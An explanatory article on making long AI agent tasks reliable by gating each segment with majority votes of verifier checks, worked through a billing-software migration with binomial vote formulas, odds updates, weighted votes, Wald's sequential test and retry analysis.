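# Majority votes of verifiers as a way to make long AI agent tasks reliable

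## Why long agent tasks fail, and what a checking gate does

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and using the result to choose the next one. If an early mistake goes unnoticed, the agent builds on it, and a long job can fail even though most of its parts are sound. One remedy is to split the job into pieces and have several checkers judge each piece by majority vote before the next one starts. Majority voting among fallible judges is much older than AI, but its application to agents is new, and much of the theory specific to agents rests on recent preprints.

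Suppose a company wants an agent to move its billing software from an old framework to a new one. The software has 20 modules (customer records, invoices, tax, refunds and so on), and the agent converts them in order because later modules call on earlier ones. If it gets the rounding of amounts wrong in the invoice module, the tax and refund modules inherit the mistake. The conversion of each module is a *segment*, a stretch of agent work that a checker judges as a unit before the next begins.

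### How errors compound

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a segment right on its first attempt. If p is the same for every segment, the segments fail independently and nobody repairs an error, a task of n segments succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

With p = 0.95, the agent gets all ten segments of a task right with probability 0.60, and all 20 modules of the migration right with probability 0.36. With p = 0.99, it gets all 100 segments of a longer task right with probability 0.37. For the agent to get all n segments right with probability 1 − δ, its error rate per segment can be at most roughly δ/n. A 95% chance of success allows about one bad module in 390 when there are 20 modules, and one in 1,950 when there are 100.

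The law pⁿ can hold even when segments are not independent. The exact probability of a faultless run is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the chance that a segment is good *given that all the earlier ones were*. What the agent does after its first bad segment doesn't affect this product, because the run has already failed. The product equals pⁿ when every factor equals p.

### What current agents do on longer tasks

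Agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate as a function of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

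METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The Decoder, in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026), reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond that length. The 80% horizon was about 3 hours in figures from May, while the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gave it as 4 hours in November. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore shortens the feasible task by a factor of four or more. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If pⁿ held exactly, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

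The exact hours are somewhat uncertain. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding. Work that requires judgement is also the hardest to check automatically, which is a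 problem for any checking scheme.

Agents also fail more often on longer tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. These drops are smaller than pⁿ predicts; doubling the length should have cut 46% to about 21%. Naam, who thinks that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice, puts the 80% horizon on such internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI number includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

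Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied length more directly. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times per task under each of two agent set-ups, and completed 23,392 runs. With the plainer set-up, the mean success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person five minutes or less, 59.8% on those that take 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those that take 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. The effect of length varied greatly with the kind of work. On a score that gives partial credit, code editing fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

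Khanal and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than pⁿ. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones and cite two models that did worse than predicted. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, where p⁴ predicts 33%, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, where the prediction was 29%. But eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, beat p⁴ on the long tasks, and the models split about evenly on the medium ones. The ratio of four also favors their conclusion, since the long tasks take a person at least six times as long as the short ones.

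Positively correlated errors make a faultless run more likely, so the proposed explanation, that a confused agent stays confused, does not account for success below pⁿ, the rate for n independent segments. Suppose two segments are each good with probability 0.9. Both are good with probability 0.81 if they are independent, and 0.90 if they always succeed or fail together. Success drops below pⁿ when later segments are harder than early ones, or when the agent works worse late in a long job even after a clean start.

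### When the law misleads

When p is an average over tasks of varying difficulty, pⁿ underestimates the success rate. Suppose half of all migrations are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.9. The average is 0.95, which would give a 60% success rate over ten segments. The true rate is 67%, because the easy half never fails. Real agents behave somewhat like this. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

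Differences *within* a task have the opposite effect. If nine modules have p = 0.99 and one hard module has p = 0.59, the average is again 0.95, but the chance of completing all ten is 54%. Someone planning a migration would do better to find the hard module than to estimate the average.

Some errors are also harmless, and agents repair others later. If half of all bad segments are harmless or get repaired, an agent with p = 0.95 finishes ten segments 78% of the time instead of 60%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so this effect is probably not small.

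Hours of human work are a poor unit for n because they don't closely track an agent's chances to go wrong. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 human minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The law pⁿ is best read as a baseline for a chain of similar segments in which one uncorrected error spoils the result, and a migration is fairly close to that.

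### The gate

Cutting a long task into short ones helps only if something at each boundary stops the failed pieces. Khanal and colleagues recommend cutting long tasks up and restarting the agent at each boundary, and they expect the success rate of the whole to approach that of a single short task. Restarting alone would not achieve this, because every piece has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, so four in a row would all succeed about 74% of the time, which is below the 79.8% it managed on the longest tasks in one go.

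The agent's own report that a module is finished is not enough. Work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A *check* is one accept-or-reject verdict on a segment, given by a *checker* (or *verifier*), which may be a model, a program or a person. The *gate* is the point where the segment passes or goes back, based on one or more checks. The *stack* is the set of m checks at one gate together with the rule that combines them, which is a majority vote unless another rule is named. In the migration, the gate after the invoice module might have a test suite, a second model that reads the changed code, and a third model that compares old and new invoices on sample data. If two of the three accept, the agent starts on the tax module.

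The table gives the quantities that describe a gate, with values for the migration when each gate has a single, rather mediocre check.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | a for one check, A for the stack | probability of accepting a bad segment | 0.20 |
| False-reject rate | r for one check, R for the stack | probability of rejecting a good segment | 0.10 |
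| Accepted-error probability | q | probability that a segment which passed the gate is bad | 0.012 |
| Target reliability | 1 − δ | required probability that every accepted segment of the whole task is good | 0.95 |
| Gate budget | none | number of checks spent, per gate or over the whole task | about 23 over the task, retries included |

It is easy to confuse A with q. A is a property of the stack: show it a bad module, and it lets the module through one time in five. The accepted-error probability depends on the agent too, since a good agent gives the gate few bad modules to miss. Bayes' rule connects them:

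q = (1 − p)A / [(1 − p)A + p(1 − R)].

With p = 0.95, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 and the denominator is 0.010 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.865, so q is about 0.012. If the agent redoes every rejected module until one passes, with the same p each time, all 20 accepted modules are good with probability (1 − q)²⁰, or about 79%. Without this mediocre check on each module, the probability is 36%. The check also rejects good work. On average, it rejects 2.7 of the 20 first attempts, and 1.9 of those have nothing wrong with them.

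But 79% is short of the 95% target. Reaching that target over 20 modules requires q of about 0.0026, which means lowering A from 20% to about 4.4% if R stays at 0.10. Finding one checker that good may be impossible, so a stack combines several mediocre ones in the hope that together they can reach that rate.

Even simple gates have helped real agents. The preprint *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes four rule-based gates that inspect what an agent is about to write and block policy violations. With a cheap model as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave nearly the same gain. Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate fired. A stronger agent's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated. Even with the gates, the cheap model failed in well over half of its runs, which is expected if a gate can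 stop only the errors it tests for.

### Votes on verdicts and votes on answers

"Voting" means two things in work on language models. In a vote on verdicts, several checkers each accept or reject the same converted invoice module. In a vote on answers, the agent converts the module several times, and the most common result wins.

The preprint *Odds Law* (2026) gives different conditions for success when checking work and when voting on answers. Checkers are useful if they accept good work more often than bad, that is, if (1 − r)/a is greater than 1. With a gate that requires unanimous acceptance and regenerates the work otherwise, enough independent checkers of this kind can reach any reliability target, even when the agent is usually wrong. For a majority vote of checkers, each checker should be right more often than not on good segments and on bad ones. When a question has one right and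 one wrong answer, a vote on answers needs the agent itself to be right more than half the time, and below that, extra votes make the result worse. When wrong answers vary, the right one can still be the most common even if the agent is right less than half the time.

*Maestro Order* (2026), another preprint, compares voting with gates in simulation. A vote among five answers reached a reliability of 0.591, while gates whose checker had a ratio (1 − r)/a of 6 reached 0.98 within eight calls. The simulated checkers obey the formulas, so these results illustrate the algebra and are not evidence about real agents. Voting on answers is also hard in a migration. Two correct conversions of the same module will rarely match line for line, so there may be no most common answer to count.

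Selection is another procedure that people sometimes confuse with gating. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a small verifier called Scout scores several finished attempts at a whole task and keeps the best. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, to 90.2%, against 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Scout always returns one of the attempts, whereas a gate can reject every attempt it checks, and does so before the agent builds on them.

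For the billing migration, three questions remain open. How much does a majority vote of m checks reduce A from the 20% of a single check, and what happens to R? How many checks and how much repeated work does the whole job need, and how do those amounts grow if there are 2,000 modules instead of 20? And how much of the benefit remains if the checkers are not *conditionally independent*, meaning that one checker's verdict still helps to predict another's even when we know whether the module is good or bad? For example, if three models all overlook the same rounding error, their three votes on that module give no more information than one.

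## How a majority vote of checks filters out bad segments

Suppose the gate in the billing migration uses three checkers instead of one for each converted module, and each checker accepts a bad module with probability 0.20. If their verdicts are conditionally independent, the probabilities multiply, so all three accept a bad module with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, where 3 is the number of ways to choose the checker that rejects. The majority therefore passes a bad module with probability 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104, about half the rate of one checker.

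### The binomial formula

For an odd number m of checks, the number of accepting votes on a bad segment follows a binomial distribution, and the stack's false-accept rate is its upper tail:

A = Σ C(m, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ, with j running from (m + 1)/2 to m.

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of m. The stack rejects a good segment when more than half of the checks reject it, so replacing a with r in the same sum gives R. When a and r are both 0.2, A and R are both 0.104 for three checks, 0.058 for five, 0.033 for seven and about 0.004 for 15.

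In the migration, r is only 0.10, so R falls faster than A. The table shows both rates and the chance that all 20 accepted modules are good if the agent redoes every rejected one. The last two columns are upper bounds on A, which are explained below.

| Checks m | A | R | All 20 modules good | (4a(1 − a))^(m/2) | exp(−2m(1/2 − a)²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
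| 3 | 0.104 | 0.028 | 89% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 94% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 97% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.00003 | 99.6% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Seven checks per module are enough to reach the 95% target, but five fall just short. The vote lowers both error rates, whereas making a single checker stricter normally lowers a, the rate of accepting bad segments, but raises r, the rate of rejecting good ones.

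All these numbers assume conditional independence, and they are too optimistic if some bad modules pass most checkers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets *a*, the chance of accepting a bad answer, differ from one bad answer to the next, so that one acceptance makes another more likely.

### Why more checks help, and when they hurt

Two extra checks can change the outcome only if the first m votes were as close as possible and both new votes go to the losing side. Write m = 2k − 1. A bad segment that had k accepts, and would have passed, now fails if both new checks reject it. A bad segment that had k − 1 accepts now passes if both accept it. Subtracting the second probability from the first shows that A falls by

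C(2k − 1, k) · [a(1 − a)]ᵏ · (1 − 2a).

With a = 0.2, going from one check to three (k = 1) lowers A by 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096, from 0.200 to 0.104.

Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly the last, so an extra pair of checks lowers A when a is below 1/2, leaves it unchanged when a is exactly 1/2, and raises it when a is above 1/2. With a = 0.6, A is 0.65 for three checks, 0.68 for five and 0.79 for 15. At this value of a, each check is more likely to accept a bad segment than to reject it, and a larger vote is more likely to return the more common verdict.

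When a is below 1/2, it is easy to bound A without computing the sum. Every pattern of votes that passes a bad segment contains at least m/2 accepts, so its probability is at most [a(1 − a)]^(m/2). There are fewer than 2ᵐ such patterns. Hence

A ≤ (4a(1 − a))^(m/2).

Since 4a(1 − a) equals 1 − 4(1/2 − a)², and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), it follows that

A ≤ exp(−2m(1/2 − a)²).

The second bound is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, and *Odds Law* uses this bound for majority votes. Lu's single-author preprint, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), applies the bound to checks that err at most a third of the time and obtains exp(−m/18).

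Both bounds overestimate the number of checks needed. With R now close to zero, the migration needs an A of at most about 4.9%. Seven checks are enough to achieve this, but the Hoeffding bound gives 17 and the tighter one gives 15. When planning a small stack, it is better to compute the sum. The bounds are more useful for showing that the number of checks required grows with the logarithm of 1/A and with the inverse square of the distance between a and 1/2.

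Because of that square, weak judges need many votes. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studied a comparator, a model that sees two candidate patches for a software bug and picks one. On one set of patches, it was 4 percentage points more likely than a coin flip to pick the right one, and 9 points more likely when it also saw more of the repository. If votes were independent and every pair equally hard, a majority vote would need about 420 votes in the first case and about 80 in the second to bring its error down to 5%.

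### Condorcet's jury and von Neumann's machines

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement. If each member is right independently with the same probability above 1/2, then the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that probability tends to 1. The argument about two extra checks proves the increase, and the exponential bounds prove the limit.

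Condorcet also tried to extend his method to three or more alternatives and found that it easily led to contradictions, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*. A gate with two verdicts avoids that problem, but a gate that chooses between accepting a module, patching it and redoing it from scratch might not.

The step from juries to machines came in John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He asked how reliable a machine can be if each of its parts fails with some probability. Long chains of such parts are a problem for the same reason long agent tasks are, because each step can introduce an error. In his example, a memory unit that may err on every cycle eventually holds content no better than a coin flip.

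His first remedy was to feed the same input to three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that outputs the value shared by at least two of its inputs. This is a vote on answers, but the arithmetic is the same as for verdicts because there are only two possible answers. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 0.104 when η is 0.2.

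But the majority organ can fail too. If it outputs the opposite of the true majority with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

For η below 1/2, this is never less than ε. Von Neumann noted that a machine that ends in a single component cannot be more reliable than that component. He also found that if ε is 1/6 or more, repeating the triplication moves the error rate towards 1/2, whatever it was at the start. If ε is smaller, the error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, organs with an 8% error rate give a final error rate of about 10%.

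These figures describe the most favorable wiring. For arbitrary networks, his proof needed ε below 0.0073. The construction roughly tripled the number of parts for each additional layer, and he called it impractical. His better solution, "multiplexing", carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and reads the bundle's state from the great majority of them. With suitable components of fixed reliability, this can make the final error arbitrarily small.

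Von Neumann credited 1951 discussions with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann recalled trying to prove that one could build a reliable computer from units that were right only slightly more than half the time. Engineers later adopted the three-copy scheme as triple-modular redundancy, and Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed how imperfect voting circuits limit it.

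In an agent system, the code that counts verdicts will hardly ever miscount, but any later step that all the verdicts pass through can fail as the faulty organ does. Suppose a script misreads the outcome of the vote and reverses it 2% of the time. With seven checks, A rises from 0.033 to 0.052, and the chance that all 20 modules are good falls from 96.5% to 94.6%, which is below the target again. Adding checks cannot push A below 2%. If a language model reads the verdicts and makes the final decision, its error rate limits the stack in the same way, and that rate is probably much higher than that of a line of code.

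### All, any, or some number in between

A majority vote works only if a and r are both below 1/2, and real checkers can come close to violating that condition. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, compared the verdicts of AI verifiers with those of a deterministic grader in 1,083 runs. The verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that the grader failed and rejected 6.6% of the work that it passed. Such a verifier is right 72% of the time if half of the work is bad, but a majority vote of 15 independent ones would accept about 48% of bad segments.

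A majority is only one rule for turning votes into a decision. If all m checks must accept, a bad segment passes with probability A = aᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. But a good segment passes only with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, so R rises to 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. If one acceptance is enough, R falls to rᵐ, but A rises to 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

Lu illustrates the difference with a checker built to give the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. With three independent checks, a bad program has a 5/32 (16%) chance of passing a majority vote and a 37/64 (58%) chance of passing if one acceptance is enough. Requiring all three to accept would lower the chance to 1/64, but good programs would then fail 58% of the time. An engineer who reruns a flaky test until it passes is also treating one acceptance as enough.

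For the migration, with a = 0.20 and r = 0.10, the rules compare as follows.

| The gate accepts if | A | R | All 20 modules good |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only check accepts | 0.200 | 0.100 | 79% |
| any of 3 accepts | 0.488 | 0.001 | 60% |
| 2 of 3 accept (majority) | 0.104 | 0.028 | 89% |
| all 3 accept | 0.008 | 0.271 | 99% |
| 3 of 4 accept (majority, a tie rejects) | 0.027 | 0.052 | 97% |
| 3 of 5 accept (majority) | 0.058 | 0.009 | 94% |
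| 4 of 5 accept | 0.007 | 0.081 | 99% |

Four checks meet the 95% target if at least three must accept, whereas a simple majority of an odd number of checks needs seven. Requiring four of five does better still, and it also rejects slightly fewer good modules than a single check does. A simple majority treats false accepts and false rejects alike, but in the migration a false accept is much worse because it can spoil everything after it, while a false reject only means converting one module again. A cut-off above one half is therefore usually better when work is easy to redo.

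How high can it go? As m grows, the share of checks that accept a bad segment settles near a, and the share that accept a good segment settles near 1 − r. Any cut-off c strictly between a and 1 − r will eventually tell the two apart. The Hoeffding bounds become

A ≤ exp(−2m(c − a)²) and R ≤ exp(−2m(1 − r − c)²).

If each checker accepts 60% of bad segments and 90% of good ones, adding checkers makes a majority vote more likely to accept a bad segment. With 40 checks, the vote accepts 87% of bad segments. If the gate instead requires three quarters of the checks to accept, it accepts 13% of bad segments with 20 checks and 3.5% with 40. It rejects 1.1% of good segments with 20 checks and 0.15% with 40. So a checker that accepts most bad segments can still be useful if it accepts good ones noticeably more often.

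The same remedy works on paper for the TeamBench verifiers. Requiring 12 acceptances out of 15 would bring A to about 1.6% and R to about 1.4%. But this calculation assumes that every verifier has the pooled error rates on every task and that their verdicts are independent. The false-reject rate alone ranged from 0% to 19% across model providers, and a false-accept rate near one half could easily be an average over flaws that verifiers nearly always catch and flaws that they nearly always miss. The 1.6% figure is therefore best seen as the lowest A one could hope for.

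When r is zero, raising the cut-off to unanimity rejects no good work. Sunkaraneni and colleagues assume in their main theorem that critics never reject a sound step and catch an unsound one with probability at least β. An unsound step then survives m independent critics with probability at most (1 − β)ᵐ. Even if each critic caught only 30% of errors, requiring ten to approve would let fewer than 3% through. The paper presents the assumption as a convenient idealization, and its appendix allows for false rejections. A suite of correct tests comes close to this ideal, as long as the tests are not flaky.

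### What one acceptance is worth

The all-accept rule has a simple interpretation in terms of odds. The odds that a segment is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad. For a freshly converted module they are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The central lemma of Odds Law, a single-author preprint by Hidayet Aksu, is that an accepting gate multiplies these odds by the ratio of its two acceptance rates:

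odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − r)/a.

This restates Bayes' rule, so it needs no experimental support. In the migration, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so one acceptance raises the odds that a segment is correct from 19 to 85.5. This gives the accepted-error probability q of 0.012 found earlier.

If k conditionally independent gates all accept, the odds are multiplied k times. Two acceptances bring them to 385 and three to about 1,730. The number of gates needed to bring q down to a given level is therefore

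k ≥ ln[ (1 − q)/q × (1 − p)/p ] / ln[ (1 − r)/a ].

The migration needs odds of about 389 per module, so two acceptances miss the target by a hair and three exceed it comfortably.

Aksu's example starts with an agent that is right 55% of the time and uses gates with a = r = 0.2, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 4. The reliability of accepted work rises from 0.55 to 0.83 after one gate, 0.951 after two, 0.987 after three, 0.997 after four and 0.9992 after five. According to the preprint, reaching the same reliability by voting would take about 1,400 votes, while Aksu estimates that the five gates take a few dozen calls in all, including repeated attempts.

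The 1,400 votes are on answers from an agent that is barely better than a coin flip. A majority vote on verdicts comes much closer to matching unanimous checks. With a = r = 0.2, a majority of 21 checks gives the same 0.999 as five unanimous ones. Unanimity uses fewer checks per attempt, but all five accept good work only a third of the time, so the agent needs an average of 5.5 attempts to get one accepted, against 1.8 with the majority. If an attempt takes about as much compute as a check, both schemes need between 30 and 40 calls. Converting a billing module probably takes far more compute than reading the result, in which case the majority can use less overall.

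If (1 − r)/a is 1, an acceptance carries no information and no number of gates helps. Aksu points out that if the ratio is below 1, one can swap the verdicts and treat each rejection as an acceptance. Von Neumann likewise remarked that a component that fails more than half the time is a good component for the opposite function. The checkers that accept 60% of bad segments and 90% of good ones don't need this swap, because their ratio is 1.5, so an acceptance is still weak evidence that a segment is good.

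Each rejection multiplies the odds that a module is good by r/(1 − a), which in the migration is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. After a vote of five to none, the chance that an accepted module is bad is about 1 in 35,000, and after four to one it is about 1 in 1,000. A vote of three to two raises the odds that a module is good only from 19 to 27, so 3.6% of modules that pass this way are bad. These make up 88% of all the bad modules that the five-check majority accepts, which is why raising the cut-off from three to four helps so much.

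### Weighted votes

When checkers differ in accuracy, giving each an equal vote wastes information. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that adding less competent members can make a majority less reliable. For instance, a checker that accepts 5% of bad segments does better alone than in a majority vote with two checkers that each accept 30%, because the majority accepts 11%.

The remedy is to give each verdict a weight equal to the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds that the segment is good. An acceptance from checker i adds ln[(1 − rᵢ)/aᵢ] to the score, and a rejection adds ln[rᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)], which is negative for any useful checker. The gate accepts the segment if the total reaches a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other way of combining the same independent verdicts achieves a lower A without raising R. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the corresponding weights for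 juries in 1982.

Suppose the migration's three checkers have the following error rates.

| Checker | a | r | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.30 | 0.01 | odds × 3.3 | odds ÷ 70 |
| Model that reads the code | 0.20 | 0.10 | odds × 4.5 | odds ÷ 8 |
| Model that compares invoices | 0.10 | 0.20 | odds × 8 | odds ÷ 4.5 |

A majority vote treats every two-to-one split alike, but some splits are stronger evidence of a bad module than others. If the test suite rejects a module and both models accept it, the odds that the module is good are 19 × 4.5 × 8 / 70, or about 10 to 1, so it is bad with probability 9%. If only the invoice comparison rejects it, the odds are about 63 to 1 and the probability is 1.6%. The test suite almost never fails good code, so its rejection deserves far more weight than its acceptance. Many engineering teams already block any change that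 fails a test, even if the reviewers like it.

If all checkers have the same error rates, every acceptance has the same weight and so does every rejection. The weighted rule then reduces to a cut-off on the number of acceptances, and for identical independent checkers there is nothing better than a well-chosen cut-off. The votes favor "good" over "bad" when the share of acceptances exceeds

ln[(1 − a)/r] / ( ln[(1 − r)/a] + ln[(1 − a)/r] ).

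This is exactly one half when a = r. It is 58% for the migration's original checkers and 77% for checkers that accept 60% of bad segments, which is close to the three-quarters rule.

The weights require estimates of a and r for each checker, and errors in these estimates matter most for verdicts treated as nearly conclusive. If the test suite fails 5% of good code rather than the estimated 1%, its rejection divides the odds that the code is good by 14, not 70. A plain cut-off is less efficient but less sensitive to such errors.

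### Stopping early

A gate that runs its checks one at a time can stop as soon as the remaining votes cannot change the result. With seven checks, it can stop once four agree. Stopping early does not change A or R, and in the migration it reduces the average number of checks from seven to about 4.5.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, tested early stopping with nine language models on six sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Voting stopped once five models gave the same answer, and on average this called 32% fewer models than a full vote. The largest possible reduction was 44%, since at least five models must always answer. The models voted on answers, but the same stopping rule applies to verdicts.

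EMS also saves calls by querying the models with the highest estimated reliability first. One version measures reliability by how often a model agreed with the majority on earlier questions. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it also raises a model's reliability score when the model shares the majority's mistakes.

Larger savings are possible if the number of checks depends on how clear the evidence is. The gate can follow the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It starts with a factor of 1, multiplies it by (1 − r)/a after every acceptance and by r/(1 − a) after every rejection, and stops when the factor crosses an upper or lower limit.

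If the limits for the migration are 20 and 1/20, two acceptances in a row bring the factor to 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, and the module passes. Two rejections bring it to 1/64, and the module goes back. One of each leaves it at 0.56, so the gate collects another verdict. Three straight acceptances after that would bring the factor to 51, and the module would pass.

The upper limit also keeps the false-accept rate A at or below 1/20. Any sequence of verdicts that brings the factor to 20 is at least 20 times as likely for a good module as for a bad one. Together, these sequences have a probability of at most 1 for a good module, so they have a probability of at most 1/20 for a bad one. By the same argument, R is at most 1/20. The actual rates are lower, about 0.044 for A and 0.016 for R, because the factor usually overshoots its limit. All 20 modules are then good with probability 95%, just enough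 for the target, at an average of 2.7 checks per attempt. A simple majority of seven with early stopping averages 4.5 checks.

First-to-lead-by-k voting is a special case of the test, for checkers with a = r. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a related but stricter test for claims that a person checks with the help of a language model. This test rejects a claim after a single failed check. Each passed check increases the evidence for the claim, and the test accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. The checks need not be independent, as long as each has a known limit on the probability that a false claim passes, and that limit holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. With a limit of 0.2 per check, a false claim passes two checks at most 4% of the time. Such a limit would be hard to establish for a set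 of similar language models.

Wald's test has two practical drawbacks. The number of checks on a difficult module has no fixed maximum, so a real system would need a cutoff, such as rejecting any module still undecided after ten checks. The guarantee also depends on the assumed error rates. If the checkers accept 40% of bad modules instead of the assumed 20%, 16% of bad modules will pass on the first two checks alone.

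## Retries, repair and rollback after a rejection

A rejection leaves the agent without the module it needs for the next step. It can discard the work and start again from the last accepted state, or repair what it has. If neither works, it may have to go back further or ask a person for help. How it recovers can matter as much as the number of checks, because every new version of a module is another chance for a bad one to pass the gate.

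### The error rate of accepted work

Suppose the agent discards every rejected segment and makes a fresh attempt until one passes. The chance that an attempt passes, whether it is good or bad, is the denominator of the earlier formula for q:

s = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A.

For a bad segment to pass on attempt j, the gate must first reject j − 1 attempts. If the attempts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − s)ʲ⁻¹(1 − p)A. Summing over all j gives the same accepted-error probability as Bayes' rule,

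q = (1 − p)A / s,

and the agent needs 1/s attempts on average. A single attempt lets a bad segment through with probability (1 − p)A, and unlimited retries multiply that risk by 1/s.

For the same gate, q varies widely with the quality of the agent. With a majority vote of five checks that each err 20% of the time, A and R are both 0.058. The share of accepted segments that are bad is then 0.3% if p is 0.95, 2.6% if p is 0.7, and 12.5% if p is 0.3.

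Small values of q still add up over a long task. The table shows a task of 100 segments with p = 0.7 and the same checkers.

| Checks m | q | Attempts per segment | All 100 segments good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 1.61 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 1.48 | 7% |
| 7 | 0.015 | 1.46 | 23% |
| 15 | 0.0018 | 1.43 | 83% |
| 21 | 0.0004 | 1.43 | 96% |

The number of attempts hardly changes, since most retries follow from the agent's own 30% failure rate and not from false rejections.

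*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the running costs of agent systems, proves the same law. Its main theorem covers gates that require every check to accept. A corollary extends it to any rule for combining checks, including majority votes, and allows the checks on one attempt to depend on each other in any way. Shared errors among checkers change A and R, but not how A and R determine q. The result does require each attempt to be independent of the earlier ones and to have the same chances.

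Because a unanimous gate rejects more good work with every added check, longer tasks also need more attempts per segment. Zhao and colleagues show that this number grows in proportion to (n/δ)^α, where

α = −ln(1 − r) / ln[(1 − r)/a].

With a = r = 0.2, α is 0.16, so a task 100 times as long needs about twice as many attempts per segment. Stopping at the first rejection saves checks but doesn't reduce the number of attempts. A majority vote avoids this growth in attempts when a and r are both below one half.

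### Hard segments get more chances to slip through

Every segment in the 100-segment table has the same p. Suppose instead that two thirds of the segments are easy, with p = 0.95, and one third are hard, with p = 0.2, so the average is still 0.7. With 15 checks, a hard segment then takes about five attempts, and 1.7% of the hard segments that pass are bad, compared with 0.02% of the easy ones. The chance that all 100 segments are good falls from 83% to 56%. With five checks, it falls from 7% to less than 0.1%.

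Work that passes on a later attempt is more likely to be bad. With five checks, 2.6% of the work that passes on a first attempt is bad, compared with 10% on a second attempt and 17% on a third. By then, most of the segments that have not yet passed are hard ones, which is why the rate rises.

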